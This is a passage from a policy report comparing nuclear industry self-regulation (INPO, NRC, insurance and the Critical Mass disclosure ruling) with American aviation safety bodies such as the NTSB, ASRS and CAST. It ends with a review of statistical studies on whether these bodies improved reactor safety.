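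The NRC has some protection against relying on a lax accreditor. Law Insider's *INPO Activities Sample Clauses* reprints terms under which INPO must publish its accreditation criteria, brief NRC managers and consider the agency's recommendations. The NRC also tests and licenses reactor operators itself. But INPO has loosened its demands on members in at least one respect. Plants now renew their accreditation every six years, instead of every four as under INPO's 2007 rules. The longer interval may not mean weaker checks, because INPO now monitors plants more closely between visits.

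The accrediting board can put a plant's training programme on probation even if the plant has broken no law, because the board judges training against a standard of excellence. If the board withdraws accreditation, the plant must explain itself to the NRC. The NRC will inspect immediately if the cause was a breakdown in training or a serious safety problem, and can follow up with a binding order.

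INPO gets its authority from its members' chief executives, through its board, while the NRC gets its authority from Congress. The NRC can fine a company, order a reactor to shut down or revoke its licence, even if the company's executives disagree about the evidence. INPO's last resort is to suspend a member, which matters mainly because of what the insurer and the NRC might do next.

INPO can also prompt the NRC to use its powers. When INPO staff find something that the law requires a utility to report, they tell the utility's managers. If the managers do not report a breach of federal rules, INPO takes responsibility for making sure the NRC learns of it. This policy limits INPO's confidentiality, though outsiders cannot see how often INPO has used it.

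### The Critical Mass ruling

Anyone can normally use the Freedom of Information Act to request documents that have been given to a government agency. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, an anti-nuclear campaign group, used the act to ask the NRC for INPO reports on significant events at nuclear plants. INPO had given the NRC the reports voluntarily, on condition that the agency did not release them without INPO's consent. In 2010 INPO renamed the programme that produced the reports and revised its agreement with the NRC to reflect the change (Andersen, 2010, *Updated Memorandum of Agreement*).

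The act lets agencies withhold confidential commercial information, and the two sides disagreed about what counts as confidential. Under a 1974 precedent, an agency had to show that release would probably either make it harder for the government to get necessary information in future or cause the supplier substantial competitive harm. The campaign group argued that publishing the reports would not stop the NRC from getting them, because it could use its legal powers to demand them.

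The Critical Mass Energy Project won before a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit in April 1991. That September, a majority of the court's judges voted to rehear the case together and set aside the panel's judgment (order in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 1991).

In August 1992 the full court ruled for the NRC. It kept the 1974 test for information that companies must hand over, but adopted an easier one for information they give voluntarily, which is confidential if the supplier does not customarily release it to the public. INPO did not release its event reports, so the NRC could withhold them. The court also declined to make the NRC compel companies to provide information, and left the agency to decide how best to get what it needed. Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, later a Supreme Court justice, dissented and would have kept the 1974 test for both kinds of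 information.

The ruling favored voluntary cooperation, because INPO could share its reports with the regulator and still keep them from the public. Reports submitted under a legal order would have faced the stricter test. In 2019 the Supreme Court, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, dropped the requirement to show substantial competitive harm, which made compulsory submissions easier to protect too.

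The 1992 case concerned event reports written for the whole industry. INPO's evaluations of individual plants have a simpler protection from disclosure, because NRC staff read them at the plant and the Freedom of Information Act covers only records that an agency holds.

### Candour against a public check

INPO defends secrecy as necessary for frank interviews, and it asks members not to use its documents in lawsuits or for competitive advantage. The Peach Bottom shutdown shows why a company might fear publication, since a public INPO report on weak management would have helped the consumer representatives who were fighting Philadelphia Electric over the cost of replacement power. If every finding could become evidence, a company's lawyers would have good reason to prepare its staff for each interview and contest each line of the draft report.

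However, INPO already shares its evaluations with NEIL, which can charge a company more because of them, and the system has survived. People can evidently be frank even when a report has consequences. INPO might reply that the company pays the higher premium, whereas publicity could expose an individual worker or help a plaintiff.

That reply supports protecting interview notes better than it supports hiding the overall rating, which doesn't identify any worker. Publishing only the ratings would let outsiders see whether INPO's ratings had drifted upwards, or whether a plant had a good rating just before a serious failure. But companies might fight harder over a public rating, and evaluators might become reluctant to give a bad one. Nobody has tried this with INPO, so we can only guess how large that effect would be.

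The case for more openness is stronger when the regulator relies on the industry's work. A secret industry inspection does little harm to public accountability if it adds to the NRC's own, but if it replaces part of the NRC's inspection, people living near a plant lose access to findings they could once have read. The NRC's plan to cut its inspections makes that loss more likely.

### What membership costs

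In January 2025, INPO had an operating budget of about $110 million, funded mostly by members' dues. Its board approves the dues each year and divides them by the number of sites and reactors each member has. The American tax authorities treat INPO as a charity that "relieves the burden of Government", and it avoids lobbying for nuclear power partly to protect that status.

INPO's budget was about a third larger than in 2007, but consumer prices rose by about half between then and the end of 2024, so the budget fell by roughly a tenth in real terms. The number of operating reactors fell by about the same proportion, from 104 to 94. INPO's real budget per reactor therefore stayed roughly the same, which is a reasonable pass on the second test of lasting vigilance.

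The industry's trade association, NEI (2026), counts 94 reactors at 54 sites. If dues covered INPO's whole budget, they would average about $2 million per site, or $1.2 million per reactor, so Devanney is roughly right that a plant pays about as much to INPO as for liability insurance. He objects that INPO is a monopoly, with no competitor to keep its costs down.

The dues are small for a power company. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told E&E News that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs a plant about $10 million. By that estimate, INPO pays for itself if it prevents one such shutdown per reactor about every eight years. Place has an obvious interest in the comparison, but the low dues help explain why utilities have not left to save money. Their chief executives also sit on the board that sets the dues, so they could agree to cut INPO's income without any utility leaving.

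### Reactors outside the scheme

These ties were built around large reactors and are weaker for some of the start-ups INPO is now trying to recruit. Reactors below 100 megawatts are outside the second insurance layer, so a company that owns only such reactors would never be billed for another company's accident. The owner of such a reactor needs at most $74 million of liability cover, and the federal government pays for further damage up to a total of $560 million.

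Start-ups without an operating plant have no accreditation to lose and no property insurance to renew. In April 2026, E&E News found that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, another of the nine, said it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework before the NRC had decided how to oversee very small reactors.

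TerraPower, which joined INPO in July, is planning a reactor of about 345 megawatts, large enough to be subject to the retrospective premium. One company is too few to show that the premium is what leads developers to join. Insurers may bring more of the others into INPO as they start building, but operators of the smallest reactors will still be outside the premium system, which gives established utilities a direct financial stake in one another's safety.

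## How aviation divides the work: investigators, confidential reports and shared data

INPO handles inspections, training, event reports and assistance within one organisation. In American commercial aviation, by contrast, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects confidential reports, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) chooses fixes and the FAA makes rules. The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) database pools information from airlines.

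One reason to keep these jobs apart is that they need different kinds of trust. An investigator must be free to blame the regulator, while a pilot who has made a mistake is more likely to describe it to someone who can't suspend his licence. The crash of TWA Flight 514 in December 1974 involved both problems.

### TWA 514 and the warnings before it

On 1 December 1974 heavy snow diverted TWA Flight 514, a Boeing 727 bound for Washington National Airport, to Dulles International in Virginia. According to the FAA's *Boeing 727-231*, a case history of the crash, the controller cleared the crew for their approach when they were at 7,000 feet and 44 miles from the airport. The captain remarked, "Eighteen hundred is the bottom", and the first officer began to descend.

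A height of 1,800 feet was safe only on a later part of the approach. Over the hills west of the airport the minimum was 3,400 feet, which appeared on the overhead view of the crew's chart but not on the side view. The captain noticed the higher figure during the descent, but after discussing it the crew decided it did not apply because the controller had cleared them for the approach. The aircraft levelled off at 1,800 feet and hit Mount Weather, about 25 miles from the airport, killing all 92 people on board.

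The crew and the controller had each relied on the other to keep the aircraft clear of the ground. Pilots had become used to radar guidance and expected the controller to give them a height limit if they needed one. The controller thought the crew was doing its own navigation and was therefore responsible for avoiding terrain.

Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same place and narrowly missed the mountaintop. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), an anniversary history of ASRS, explains that the airline told its own pilots about the incident, but no system existed for telling pilots elsewhere.

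That near miss is the usual but incomplete explanation of why ASRS exists, because the FAA had known about the underlying confusion for years. According to the NTSB's 1975 accident report, the US Air Force questioned the FAA's approach procedures in 1967. The FAA promised to make controllers include altitude information in approach clearances, but the change it made to their manual fell short of that. The Air Force and the FAA were still writing to each other about the problem ten days after the crash.

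TWA had also complained, writing to the FAA in July 1970 that the situation was potentially disastrous. The FAA replied that it was studying the matter. That December it sent controllers a notice about the misunderstanding, but cancelled the notice six months later. The controllers' manual in force in 1974 told them to delay a clearance or add altitude limits where terrain required it. FAA witnesses argued that this instruction did not cover Flight 514 because the crew were navigating for themselves.

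A reporting system could have spread United's warning to other airlines. It would have helped much less with the complaints from the Air Force and TWA, which had already reached the FAA. Dealing with those required someone outside the agency who could say publicly that it had failed to act.

### An investigator outside the regulator's department

The United States took several decades to settle who should investigate air accidents. Congress gave the job to the Commerce Department in 1926. An independent Air Safety Board was set up in 1938 but lasted only fourteen months. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which also regulated airlines, then took over the work. The NTSB started in 1967 with 185 staff from that board, according to State Aviation Journal's *National Transportation Safety Board Marks 50 Years of Saving Lives*.

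The NTSB was independent in principle, but it was part of the new Department of Transportation, which also contained the FAA. Its money and administrative support came through the department, according to Lush and Hinton's *National Transportation Safety Board*. In 1974 Congress decided to separate the NTSB from the department, and the split took effect on 1 April 1975. The NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board* explains that the department has broad responsibilities for operating and regulating transport, so an accident may expose the department's own failings.

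In the TWA 514 inquiry, for example, investigators read out the last 15 minutes of the flight data recorder and combined the recordings to plot the aircraft's track. They mapped the wreckage, examined the engines and surviving instruments, and reviewed the crew's medical records. They found no evidence that the aircraft had failed before it hit the trees.

The investigators then looked at what the crew and controller had believed, and why. At a public hearing, pilots testified that they often did not know exactly where they were relative to the high ground on their charts. FAA officials testified that pilots did not need to know which radar services they were receiving. The investigators compared the pilots' manual with the controllers' manual, checked how the government drew its approach charts, and read the FAA's correspondence with the Air Force and TWA.

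The report contained 24 findings, a statement of probable cause and 14 recommendations. The NTSB mainly blamed the crew for descending too early, and attributed the misunderstanding to unclear air traffic procedures. It also said the FAA had contributed by failing to resolve a confusion it had known about for several years. An investigator that depended on the Transportation Department for its budget might have reached the same conclusion, but it would have had more reason to soften it.

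The NTSB cannot order anyone to follow its recommendations, but the FAA acted on many of them after TWA 514. It required airliners to carry ground proximity warning systems, which sound an alarm when an aircraft is approaching the ground too fast. It also changed its procedures so that controllers gave altitude limits on approaches like TWA 514's, and it modified their radar system to alert them when an aircraft strayed from its expected altitude.

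By August 2024 the NTSB had issued more than 15,500 recommendations across all forms of transport and closed over 12,700 of them. It reports that recipients carried out the recommended action in 82 percent of closed cases, a high rate for a body without legal force. Roughly 2,300 recommendations were closed without the recommended action, and about 2,800 were still open. The percentage counts a minor change to a manual the same as an expensive change to every aircraft, so it doesn't show whether recipients refuse costly requests more often.

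The NTSB's influence comes largely from publicity. It publishes its reports, names the organisations at fault, and leaves the FAA to explain to Congress and the press why it has refused a recommendation. Congress also uses the findings when it writes laws. After a collision near Washington killed 67 people in January 2025, the NTSB issued urgent recommendations in March to restrict a helicopter route. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's bill text, *ANS to HR 7613* (2026), cites those recommendations.

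INPO, by contrast, gives its diagnoses in private. The NTSB can publish its findings because it does not rely on an airline's goodwill to start an investigation. The NTSB's weakness is that most of its work begins after something has gone badly wrong, and pilots know about many dangerous situations that never get that far.

### What happens to a pilot's report

The FAA started its own reporting programme in May 1975, five months after the TWA crash. Within a year it had asked NASA to take over. In a circular that NASA quotes, the FAA reasoned that people would report more if NASA received and analysed the raw reports, because that would protect their anonymity. NASA had researchers who studied human error, and it had no power to punish pilots. The NASA-run programme, ASRS, opened on 15 April 1976.

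An airline pilot who misreads a marking and taxis onto the wrong stretch of pavement can report it online or by post. The identification strip at the top of the form carries the pilot's name and address. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, and they decide whether the report needs urgent action, fuller analysis or only a broad classification.

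If the report needs fuller analysis, an analyst may phone the pilot to clear up a detail, which is possible only because NASA still has his name. Staff then combine his account with any others about the same event and remove everything that could identify him. NASA sends the strip back to the pilot as proof that he reported, and destroys the original report. The edited account goes into a public database, which researchers, airlines and journalists can search.

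NASA can warn people before it finishes all this. When a report describes a continuing hazard, NASA sends an alert, without names, to whoever can fix the problem. It sends an alert bulletin in urgent cases and a "For Your Information" notice in others. NASA discusses some cases in a monthly call with the FAA.

In 2023 NASA sent a notice of this kind about taxiway markings at Los Angeles International Airport. The airport replied that the area met the required standards but that the markings might be hard to see in bad weather. It promised to enlarge a painted X marking pavement that aircraft should not use, and to move it closer to the runway edge. Meeting the standard had not removed the hazard, and the Kemeny Commission had found a similar problem with nuclear rules. ASRS has no authority to correct a problem itself, so the airport was free to do nothing.

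### The limits on immunity

People often call the pilot's protection "immunity", but the FAA's waiver is narrower than that. The FAA can still find that he broke a rule. It agrees not to fine him or suspend his licence if he meets four conditions:

1. He broke the rule by accident and not on purpose.
2. The event did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that he is unfit to fly.
3. The FAA has not found him in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
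4. He sent the report to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of the date when he learned of it or should have.

The ten-day limit encourages pilots to report quickly, often before they know whether the FAA has noticed the mistake. The returned strip lets them prove they met the deadline, although NASA no longer has their names. A pilot can therefore report out of self-interest and still give other pilots useful information.

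The conditions also leave gaps. A crew that habitually and deliberately skips a check gets no waiver, although such habits are a typical form of drift. Colleagues can still report the habit in confidence, but the crew members, who know the details best, have the least reason to report it. If an accident follows, the waiver does not apply and the case goes to the NTSB.

Although NASA is independent of the FAA, in 2007 it withheld the results of an $11.3 million survey of pilots about safety, saying the data might harm airlines. Defense Daily reported that NASA's administrator then reversed the decision and agreed to release the results. The survey was separate from ASRS, but the episode shows that a neutral collector can still come under pressure to hold back bad news.

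### How many reports, and at what cost

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days. NASA's yearly totals for 2018 to 2023, rounded here to the nearest thousand, are far higher.

| Year | Reports to ASRS | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 99,000 | up 5% |
| 2019 | 108,000 | up 9% |
| 2020 | 66,000 | down 39% |
| 2021 | 86,000 | up 30% |
| 2022 | 96,000 | up 12% |
| 2023 | 106,000 | up 11% |

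Reports averaged about 11,000 a month in 2025, according to AIN (2025), an aviation news service, which would make about 132,000 for the year. The fall in 2020 coincided with the collapse in flying during the COVID-19 pandemic. Airline and air-taxi pilots sent just over half of the 8,846 reports in February 2026, and air traffic controllers sent only 266.

The number of reports does not show whether flying has become more or less dangerous. People choose whether to report, some airlines now pass their own staff's reports to NASA electronically, and the waiver encourages people to report as a precaution. NASA does not verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*. When reports fell in a separate programme for charter operators in 2025, the foundation that runs it warned that staff might simply be reporting less.

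Alerts are better evidence that ASRS still finds problems. From 2014 to 2023 NASA issued about 1,560 of them, roughly one for every 600 reports, and the condition of airport facilities was the most common subject. In February 2026 it issued 36, or about one for every 250 reports. NASA's published examples include several corrections, but NASA chose them, and they do not show how often recipients ignored alerts.

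The aviation reporting system is cheap to run. A NASA contract that began in 2024 is worth up to about $38.4 million if it runs to April 2029, according to Railway Age's *NASA Awards $38.4MM Contract to Support C3RS*. That is about $7.7 million a year, which also pays for a similar system for railways. Even if all the money went to aviation, it would come to about $60 per aviation report at the 2025 reporting rate.

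### How CAST chooses what to fix

Between July 1994 and January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents that killed 841 people. A White House commission responded in February 1997 with a target of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80 percent within ten years. It wanted government and industry to plan the work jointly, and CAST took on the goal that year.

Robert Matthews, an FAA safety analyst who took part in the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), described its method in AeroSafety World (2007). CAST's members included Boeing and Airbus, airline associations, unions of pilots and air traffic controllers, the FAA, NASA and the Defense Department. It had one chair from industry and one from government. Each member sent a senior official who could commit the organisation to specific action, and members agreed to keep what others said confidential.

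CAST began with a list of accidents from 1987 to 1996 and sorted them by type. One team studied the crashes in which crews had flown a working aircraft into the ground, as had happened to TWA 514. It chose ten well-documented cases from several countries and wrote out the sequence of events in each. At each step it looked for mistakes or omissions, including ones that the official investigators had not listed. It then proposed 106 ways to prevent these problems and scored how effective each would be.

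A separate team judged whether each fix was practical. It considered whether the technology existed, who would pay, how long the fix would take, whether it would work in daily operations, whether the public would accept it and whether it could avoid a lengthy regulatory process. This left eight projects. Analysts working on approach and landing accidents proposed 192 fixes, which CAST reduced to five further projects.

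Other teams studied loss of control, turbulence and aircraft straying onto runways. As the projects competed for money, CAST created a permanent data group to rank them. The group weighted each past accident by its severity and estimated how much of its risk each project would have removed. CAST could then compare projects on the same scale and add up their expected benefits.

By October 2007 members had completed 40 of 65 projects. Matthews reported that the risk of fatal accidents had fallen 73 percent, against a target of 80 percent. The projects would cost government and industry $540 million over 13 years, and CAST estimated they would save more than $670 million a year in accident costs.

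These are mainly calculations of what the fixes should achieve. In early 2006, with 17 of the 47 planned projects still unfinished, a working paper for ICAO (2006), the United Nations' aviation agency, had already forecast a 73 percent cut by 2007. Matthews' result was also 73 percent. Flying did become much safer over the decade, but the match is weak evidence of how much CAST contributed, because both figures came from CAST's own scoring. CAST has since adopted a second target, to cut the risk of death by at least half between 2010 and 2025, according to its slides.

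The selection process also favours fixes that are affordable and need no new rules, so an expensive change that only a regulator could impose is likely to drop out early. The NTSB, which attends CAST only as an observer, can recommend such a change without anyone's agreement. CAST needs consensus, which makes it slower to demand unwelcome changes but gives members a reason to carry out those they have accepted.

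Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, consider industry consortia key to safety in both aviation and nuclear power. CAST is voluntary but not purely an industry scheme, because the regulator is a full member. An airline that rejects a reasonable fix therefore does so in front of the agency that could later require it.

### Shared data and who can see it

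CAST first studied accidents, but when these became too rare to reveal every danger, it began to study incidents. Airlines had two sources of information about incidents. Under an aviation safety action programme, employees report errors to a scheme at their own company. Under flight operational quality assurance, an airline analyses data that its aircraft record on ordinary flights, such as how fast they descend. The recorder captures a steep approach even if the pilots do not notice it or do not think it worth reporting.

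The FAA approves both kinds of programme, and joining is voluntary. PolicyRisk's *Pilots' Data Dashboards Get FAA Green Light*, a summary of an FAA notice from 2026, reports 57 airlines in the flight-data programme, with 12 more expected to join.

ASIAS combines information from these programmes so that analysts can look for patterns that no single airline would see in its own records. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*, it holds more than 120,000 staff reports from member airlines and recorded data from "many millions" of flights. A safety specialist quoted there calls ASIAS a logical spinoff of CAST's methods. If such a database had existed in 1974, recorded data could have shown crews descending too early on the approach to Dulles, even if no one had written to NASA.

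The FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025) describes a new body that grew out of the ASIAS executive board. It takes in reports of possible hazards, checks them and assigns them to CAST or to similar teams for helicopters and private flying. VAI (2026), the helicopter industry's association, describes it as an oversight or support team for all the other teams. Airlines have "wide discretion" over whether to adopt the fixes, because no regulation requires them to.

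Under the same proposal, the FAA would refuse public requests for information that members share with the new team. A federal statute allows this protection if disclosure would discourage people from volunteering information. INPO made a similar argument in the Critical Mass case. The protection would not cover crimes, falsified records or reckless conduct. NATA (2025), a trade association for aviation businesses, supported it.

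The proposal would also keep secret whether a particular airline had adopted a fix. Secrecy about a reported error protects the person who admitted it, but that reason does not apply when an airline breaks a promise. Without this information, outsiders cannot apply the third test of lasting vigilance, whether a body keeps up its demands on members. The FAA could publish combined figures without airlines' names, which would show whether most airlines follow through but not which ones don't.

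### Who wants these bodies, and who pays

Crews have a personal reason to support ASRS, since the waiver may let them keep their licences. Their unions have seats on CAST, and in *Safer Skies* the pilots' union ALPA credited CAST's joint analysis teams with helping to change how the industry worked. When the government asked for comments on ASRS's effectiveness in June 2025, AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* urged private pilots to respond. This support does not depend on a recent crash, but it favours confidentiality, which unions may defend even where passengers would gain from more openness.

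Passengers exert pressure mainly after accidents. The crashes of the mid-1990s caused what Matthews called a crisis of public confidence, which led to the commission that set CAST's target. Airlines lose some public confidence when another company's aircraft crashes, so to some extent they share a fate, as nuclear operators do. CAST put the average cost of accident risk at $90 per flight, spread across all airlines, and expected its projects to reduce it to $32.

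Insurers also benefit from fewer crashes, because they pay for wrecked aircraft and claims. However, CAST's 2007 membership list includes no insurers or passenger groups. Aviation insurers may influence individual airlines through their prices, but CAST gives them nothing comparable to NEIL's access to INPO's evaluations.

Foreign regulators give the system support outside American politics. Canadian and European authorities joined CAST, and China committed to 27 of the team's fixes. ICAO's international standards also address voluntary incident reporting. Closing ASRS might embarrass an American administration because other countries have copied it, including Britain in 1982 and Canada in 1985. But foreign regulators could not replace the lost funding.

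| Body | Main job | Power to compel | Source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Finds causes and recommends changes | None | Congress, each year |
| ASRS | Collects confidential reports and sends alerts | None | FAA and NASA, from their yearly budgets |
| CAST | Chooses fixes from accident and incident data | None beyond members' commitments | Its members, including the FAA |
| ASIAS | Pools airlines' reports and flight data | None | FAA, with data that airlines collect |
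| FAA | Writes and enforces rules | Fines, and suspension of licences | Congress, each year |

The NTSB's spending has grown even though it depends on yearly appropriations, which Congress could cut in any year. According to OpenTheBooks' *National Transportation Safety Board*, spending rose from $37 million in 1995 to $46 million in 1997, after the run of crashes, and reached $127 million in 2023. Prices only about doubled between 1997 and 2023, so spending also grew after inflation. The NTSB therefore does well on the second test of lasting vigilance, money and staff.

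ASRS is more vulnerable to closure. It has no statutory fee like the retrospective premium and no members who would lose their insurance if it closed. Two agencies with much larger jobs fund it, and either could decide that the other should pay. Closing it would save only a few million dollars a year, which is a good reason to leave it alone, but a programme that small can also disappear without much debate. Its best protection may be that pilots use it every day and would notice at once if it closed.

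## Did safety improve because of these bodies? The statistical evidence

American reactors and airliners are much safer, on most measures, than when INPO and CAST started work. It is harder to say how much of the improvement those bodies caused. Every American nuclear plant operator belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare with, and airlines adopted CAST's fixes while also installing new equipment and adapting to new rules.

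### Shutdowns and output

The most informative long-term record for nuclear plants is the number of unplanned shutdowns. When instruments detect a serious malfunction, control rods automatically enter the reactor and stop the nuclear reaction. Engineers call this a scram. A scram protects the reactor but strains the equipment, and each one is another chance for a safety system to fail. After Three Mile Island, both INPO and the NRC made reducing scrams a goal.

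David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident*, collected the outage records of 47 American plants that were in operation before 1976. Their counts work out to these averages:

| Period | Unplanned outages per plant per year | Those that began with a scram | Average run between outages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–79 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 26 days |
| 1980–85 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 33 days |
| 1986–91 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 53 days |

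The industry's own figures show a steeper fall. Wallace gives seven automatic shutdowns a year for a typical plant in the 1980s and none in 2011. The outage records show fewer in the 1980s. Even counting scrams during planned outages, the 47 plants averaged about 4.5 a year in 1980–85 and 2.1 in 1986–91. Newer plants, which have more trouble in their first year, may explain part of the gap. Zero is plausible for a typical plant in 2011 but too low as an average for the years before it. *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (Hausman, 2013) reports that the average reactor had slightly fewer than one unplanned shutdown or power change a year, in data that run to about 2010.

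Plants also produce far more electricity than they used to. The average American capacity factor, the share of a plant's maximum output that it actually produces, was 48 percent in 1971, according to Reliabilityweb. Wallace puts a typical plant at 63 percent in the 1980s and 91 percent in 2011, and federal energy statistics still showed about 92 percent in 2024. Wallace also reports that workers' radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its earlier level between the 1980s and 2011.

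Capacity factor mainly measures productivity. A plant can raise it by refuelling faster, which may have nothing to do with safety, and many scrams last less than a day and barely affect it. Unplanned outages are closer to what INPO was set up to prevent, so they are a better measure of its effect.

### Outage risk before and after the accident

Simple counts of outages can mislead. A plant that is already out of service cannot have another outage, so a badly run plant that spends months under repair may look reliable. The risk of an outage also varies within a run. It is high in the first few days after a restart, then falls, and rises again if the run is very long.

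David and colleagues dealt with this by estimating the risk of an unplanned outage on a given day of a run, using a standard statistical method called a proportional hazards model. They analysed 5,349 runs between 1976 and 1991. In simplified form, the model is:

*h*(*t*) = λ(*t*) × exp(α + *xβ*)

Here *h*(*t*) is the risk of an unplanned outage at time *t* after a restart, and λ(*t*) is the pattern of risk common to all plants. The term α has a separate value for each plant in each of the three periods, which captures how risky the plant was then. The term *xβ* adjusts for the time since the last refuelling, the length of the previous outage and whether the plant was in its first year.

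After adjustment, the average risk in 1980–85 was 0.80 of its 1976–79 level (95 percent confidence interval 0.73 to 0.87), and in 1986–91 it was 0.51 of that level (0.46 to 0.56). The unadjusted number of outages per plant had fallen by more than 60 percent, so the measured improvement is smaller after adjustment but still large.

Most of the improvement came from the riskiest plants. Twelve of the 15 riskiest had a statistically significant fall in risk, compared with three of the 15 safest. The Palisades plant in Michigan began with the highest risk, more than twice the average, and ended slightly below the original average. The gap in risk between the safest and riskiest plants roughly halved.

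The results for individual plants suggest that a low outage rate is weak evidence of safety. Before the accident, the plant with the lowest outage risk was the first reactor at Three Mile Island. It had the same valve flaw as the neighboring reactor that melted, but the flaw had not caused frequent outages. Commonwealth Edison's two Zion reactors cut their outage risk by more than half, yet INPO still strongly criticized the company in 1997. At Peach Bottom, where INPO began pressing the owner in 1984, neither reactor had improved by a statistically significant amount by 1986–91. The NRC's shutdown order kept both idle for part of that period, so the Peach Bottom estimates rest on fewer runs.

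### Several causes at once

Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, told E&E News that today's levels of safety and reliability "are possible because of what INPO does". David and colleagues were more cautious, writing that they could not determine from their results how much of the change came from the efforts of the NRC and the utilities, but that those efforts may have played a major role.

**New NRC rules** are the rival explanation that is hardest to separate from INPO's influence. In the year after the accident, the NRC issued an action plan that called for redesigned control rooms and more training. It inspected plants more often and demanded more detailed reports, and in the late 1980s it kept several plants shut for years. INPO was pressing for better training at the same time, so nobody can tell how much each body contributed to the increase in full-scale control-room simulators, from 12 in 1979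 to 71 in 1988. The industry also employed eight times as many training staff by 1989 as it had a decade earlier.

Some economists have studied the same events without giving INPO a central part. Rust and Rothwell (*Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, 1995) treated the accident as a natural experiment that suddenly and permanently intensified NRC regulation. They also point to state regulators, who became more likely to stop utilities from charging customers for operating costs. Having to pay for its own mistakes gives a utility a financial reason to make fewer of them, regardless of what its peers think.

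The NRC's maintenance rule came too late to explain much of the fall before 1992. Miller's history of NRC maintenance regulation, *Maintaining the Atom* (2019), dates the proposed rule to November 1988 and the final version to July 1991. The rule is a more likely cause of improvements later in the 1990s.

**Operators' experience** explains some of the improvement, but probably not its timing. Plants usually get more reliable as their staff learn how to run them, and earlier studies found that this learning slows sharply after about ten years. The 47 plants were reaching that age in the mid-1980s, but their improvement sped up. Reforms that took years to put in place fit this pattern better than experience does. INPO's reforms and the NRC's fit it equally well, so the timing can't separate their effects.

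Another possibility is that the worst plants had been unlucky in 1976–79 and then returned to normal, an effect called regression to the mean. David and colleagues considered this highly implausible because the safest plants stayed stable. Their table supports the idea slightly more than they allowed, since the only three plants with a higher estimated risk at the end than at the beginning were among the six safest at the start. But luck cannot explain why the average across all the plants fell by half.

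Closing weak plants improves an industry's average even if no plant gets better. The first reactor at Browns Ferry in Alabama, which had the fourth-highest outage risk before the accident, shut in 1985 and did not run again until 2007, so it drops out of the later figures. This effect is too small to account for the whole change. If the five riskiest of the 47 plants had closed and the others had stayed as they were, the average risk would have fallen by only about 8 percent.

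Utilities also saved money at the 27 plants whose outage risk fell significantly. Unplanned outages at those plants dropped by a total of 125 days a year, which saved about $48 million a year in replacement power at the wholesale prices of the time. Utilities might have pursued some of that saving without inspectors, but they had the same incentive before 1979 and acted on it less.

Khan's MIT master's thesis, *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations* (1998), tried to isolate INPO's contribution with a computer simulation. Khan modelled how information moves through the industry and how INPO runs itself, then linked this to an existing model of a nuclear utility. E&E News describes MIT research from the same year, almost certainly this thesis, in which INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Because the results depend on assumptions about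 how utilities learn from INPO, the simulation can show that the explanation is coherent, but not how large the effect was at real plants.

INPO has evaluated and rated every plant for decades, and it could make a better test possible by sharing its old ratings with researchers in confidence. They could then check whether plants that narrowly received a poor rating improved faster than plants that narrowly avoided one. That would still measure only the effect of a poor rating, not the effect of having INPO at all.

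### When half the reactors changed hands

Electricity reform in the late 1990s allows a better comparison than the aftermath of Three Mile Island because it affected only some plants. About half of American reactors passed from utilities with state-controlled prices to companies that sold power in competitive markets. Critics feared the new owners would neglect safety to increase profits.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this by comparing the change in safety at reactors that were sold with the change over the same years at reactors that were not. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes anything that affected the whole industry equally. The two groups had similar safety records in 1996–98, before the sales. In the dissertation version of the study, which covers 103 reactors, she estimated the following changes after a sale:

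| Measure | Change after sale | Change after sale, for a given level of output |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned shutdowns and power changes | down 17% | down 28% |
| Fires | down 46% | down 54% |
| Serious NRC enforcement actions | down 35% | down 42% |

The second set of estimates allows for the sold reactors running more of the time, which gave them more chances for something to go wrong. The first set is imprecise, and for both shutdowns and enforcement actions it is consistent with anything from a substantial fall to a rise of about 6 percent. Workers' total radiation exposure also fell by an estimated 25 percent, but that estimate is also imprecise.

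Hausman's explanation is that a competitive owner loses profit whenever a reactor is idle, whereas a regulated utility could pass much of the cost of replacement power on to its customers. Some of the maintenance that prevents outages also makes a plant safer. Large owners could also share expertise among their reactors. Entergy, for example, flew a specialist and his equipment between reactors on the company jet to fix a generator.

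Lower numbers might instead mean that the new owners hid problems. Hausman chose measures that are hard to conceal, such as power changes, which a plant's output meters record. She also found fewer NRC violations at the sold plants for withholding information or punishing workers who raised safety concerns. Concealment is a reasonable worry with other measures. Bizet (2017) studied safety events at French nuclear stations and found that local monitoring made managers follow the reporting guidelines more closely but did not change how much care they took over safety.

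The safety gains have not held up well on re-examination. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they saw as problems in the data and methods used to study emergency shutdowns. The effect of a sale became much smaller and less statistically significant, and it lost significance entirely when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman replied in a published *Comment*. The safest reading is that competition did not make American reactors noticeably less safe, and that the evidence that it made them safer is weak.

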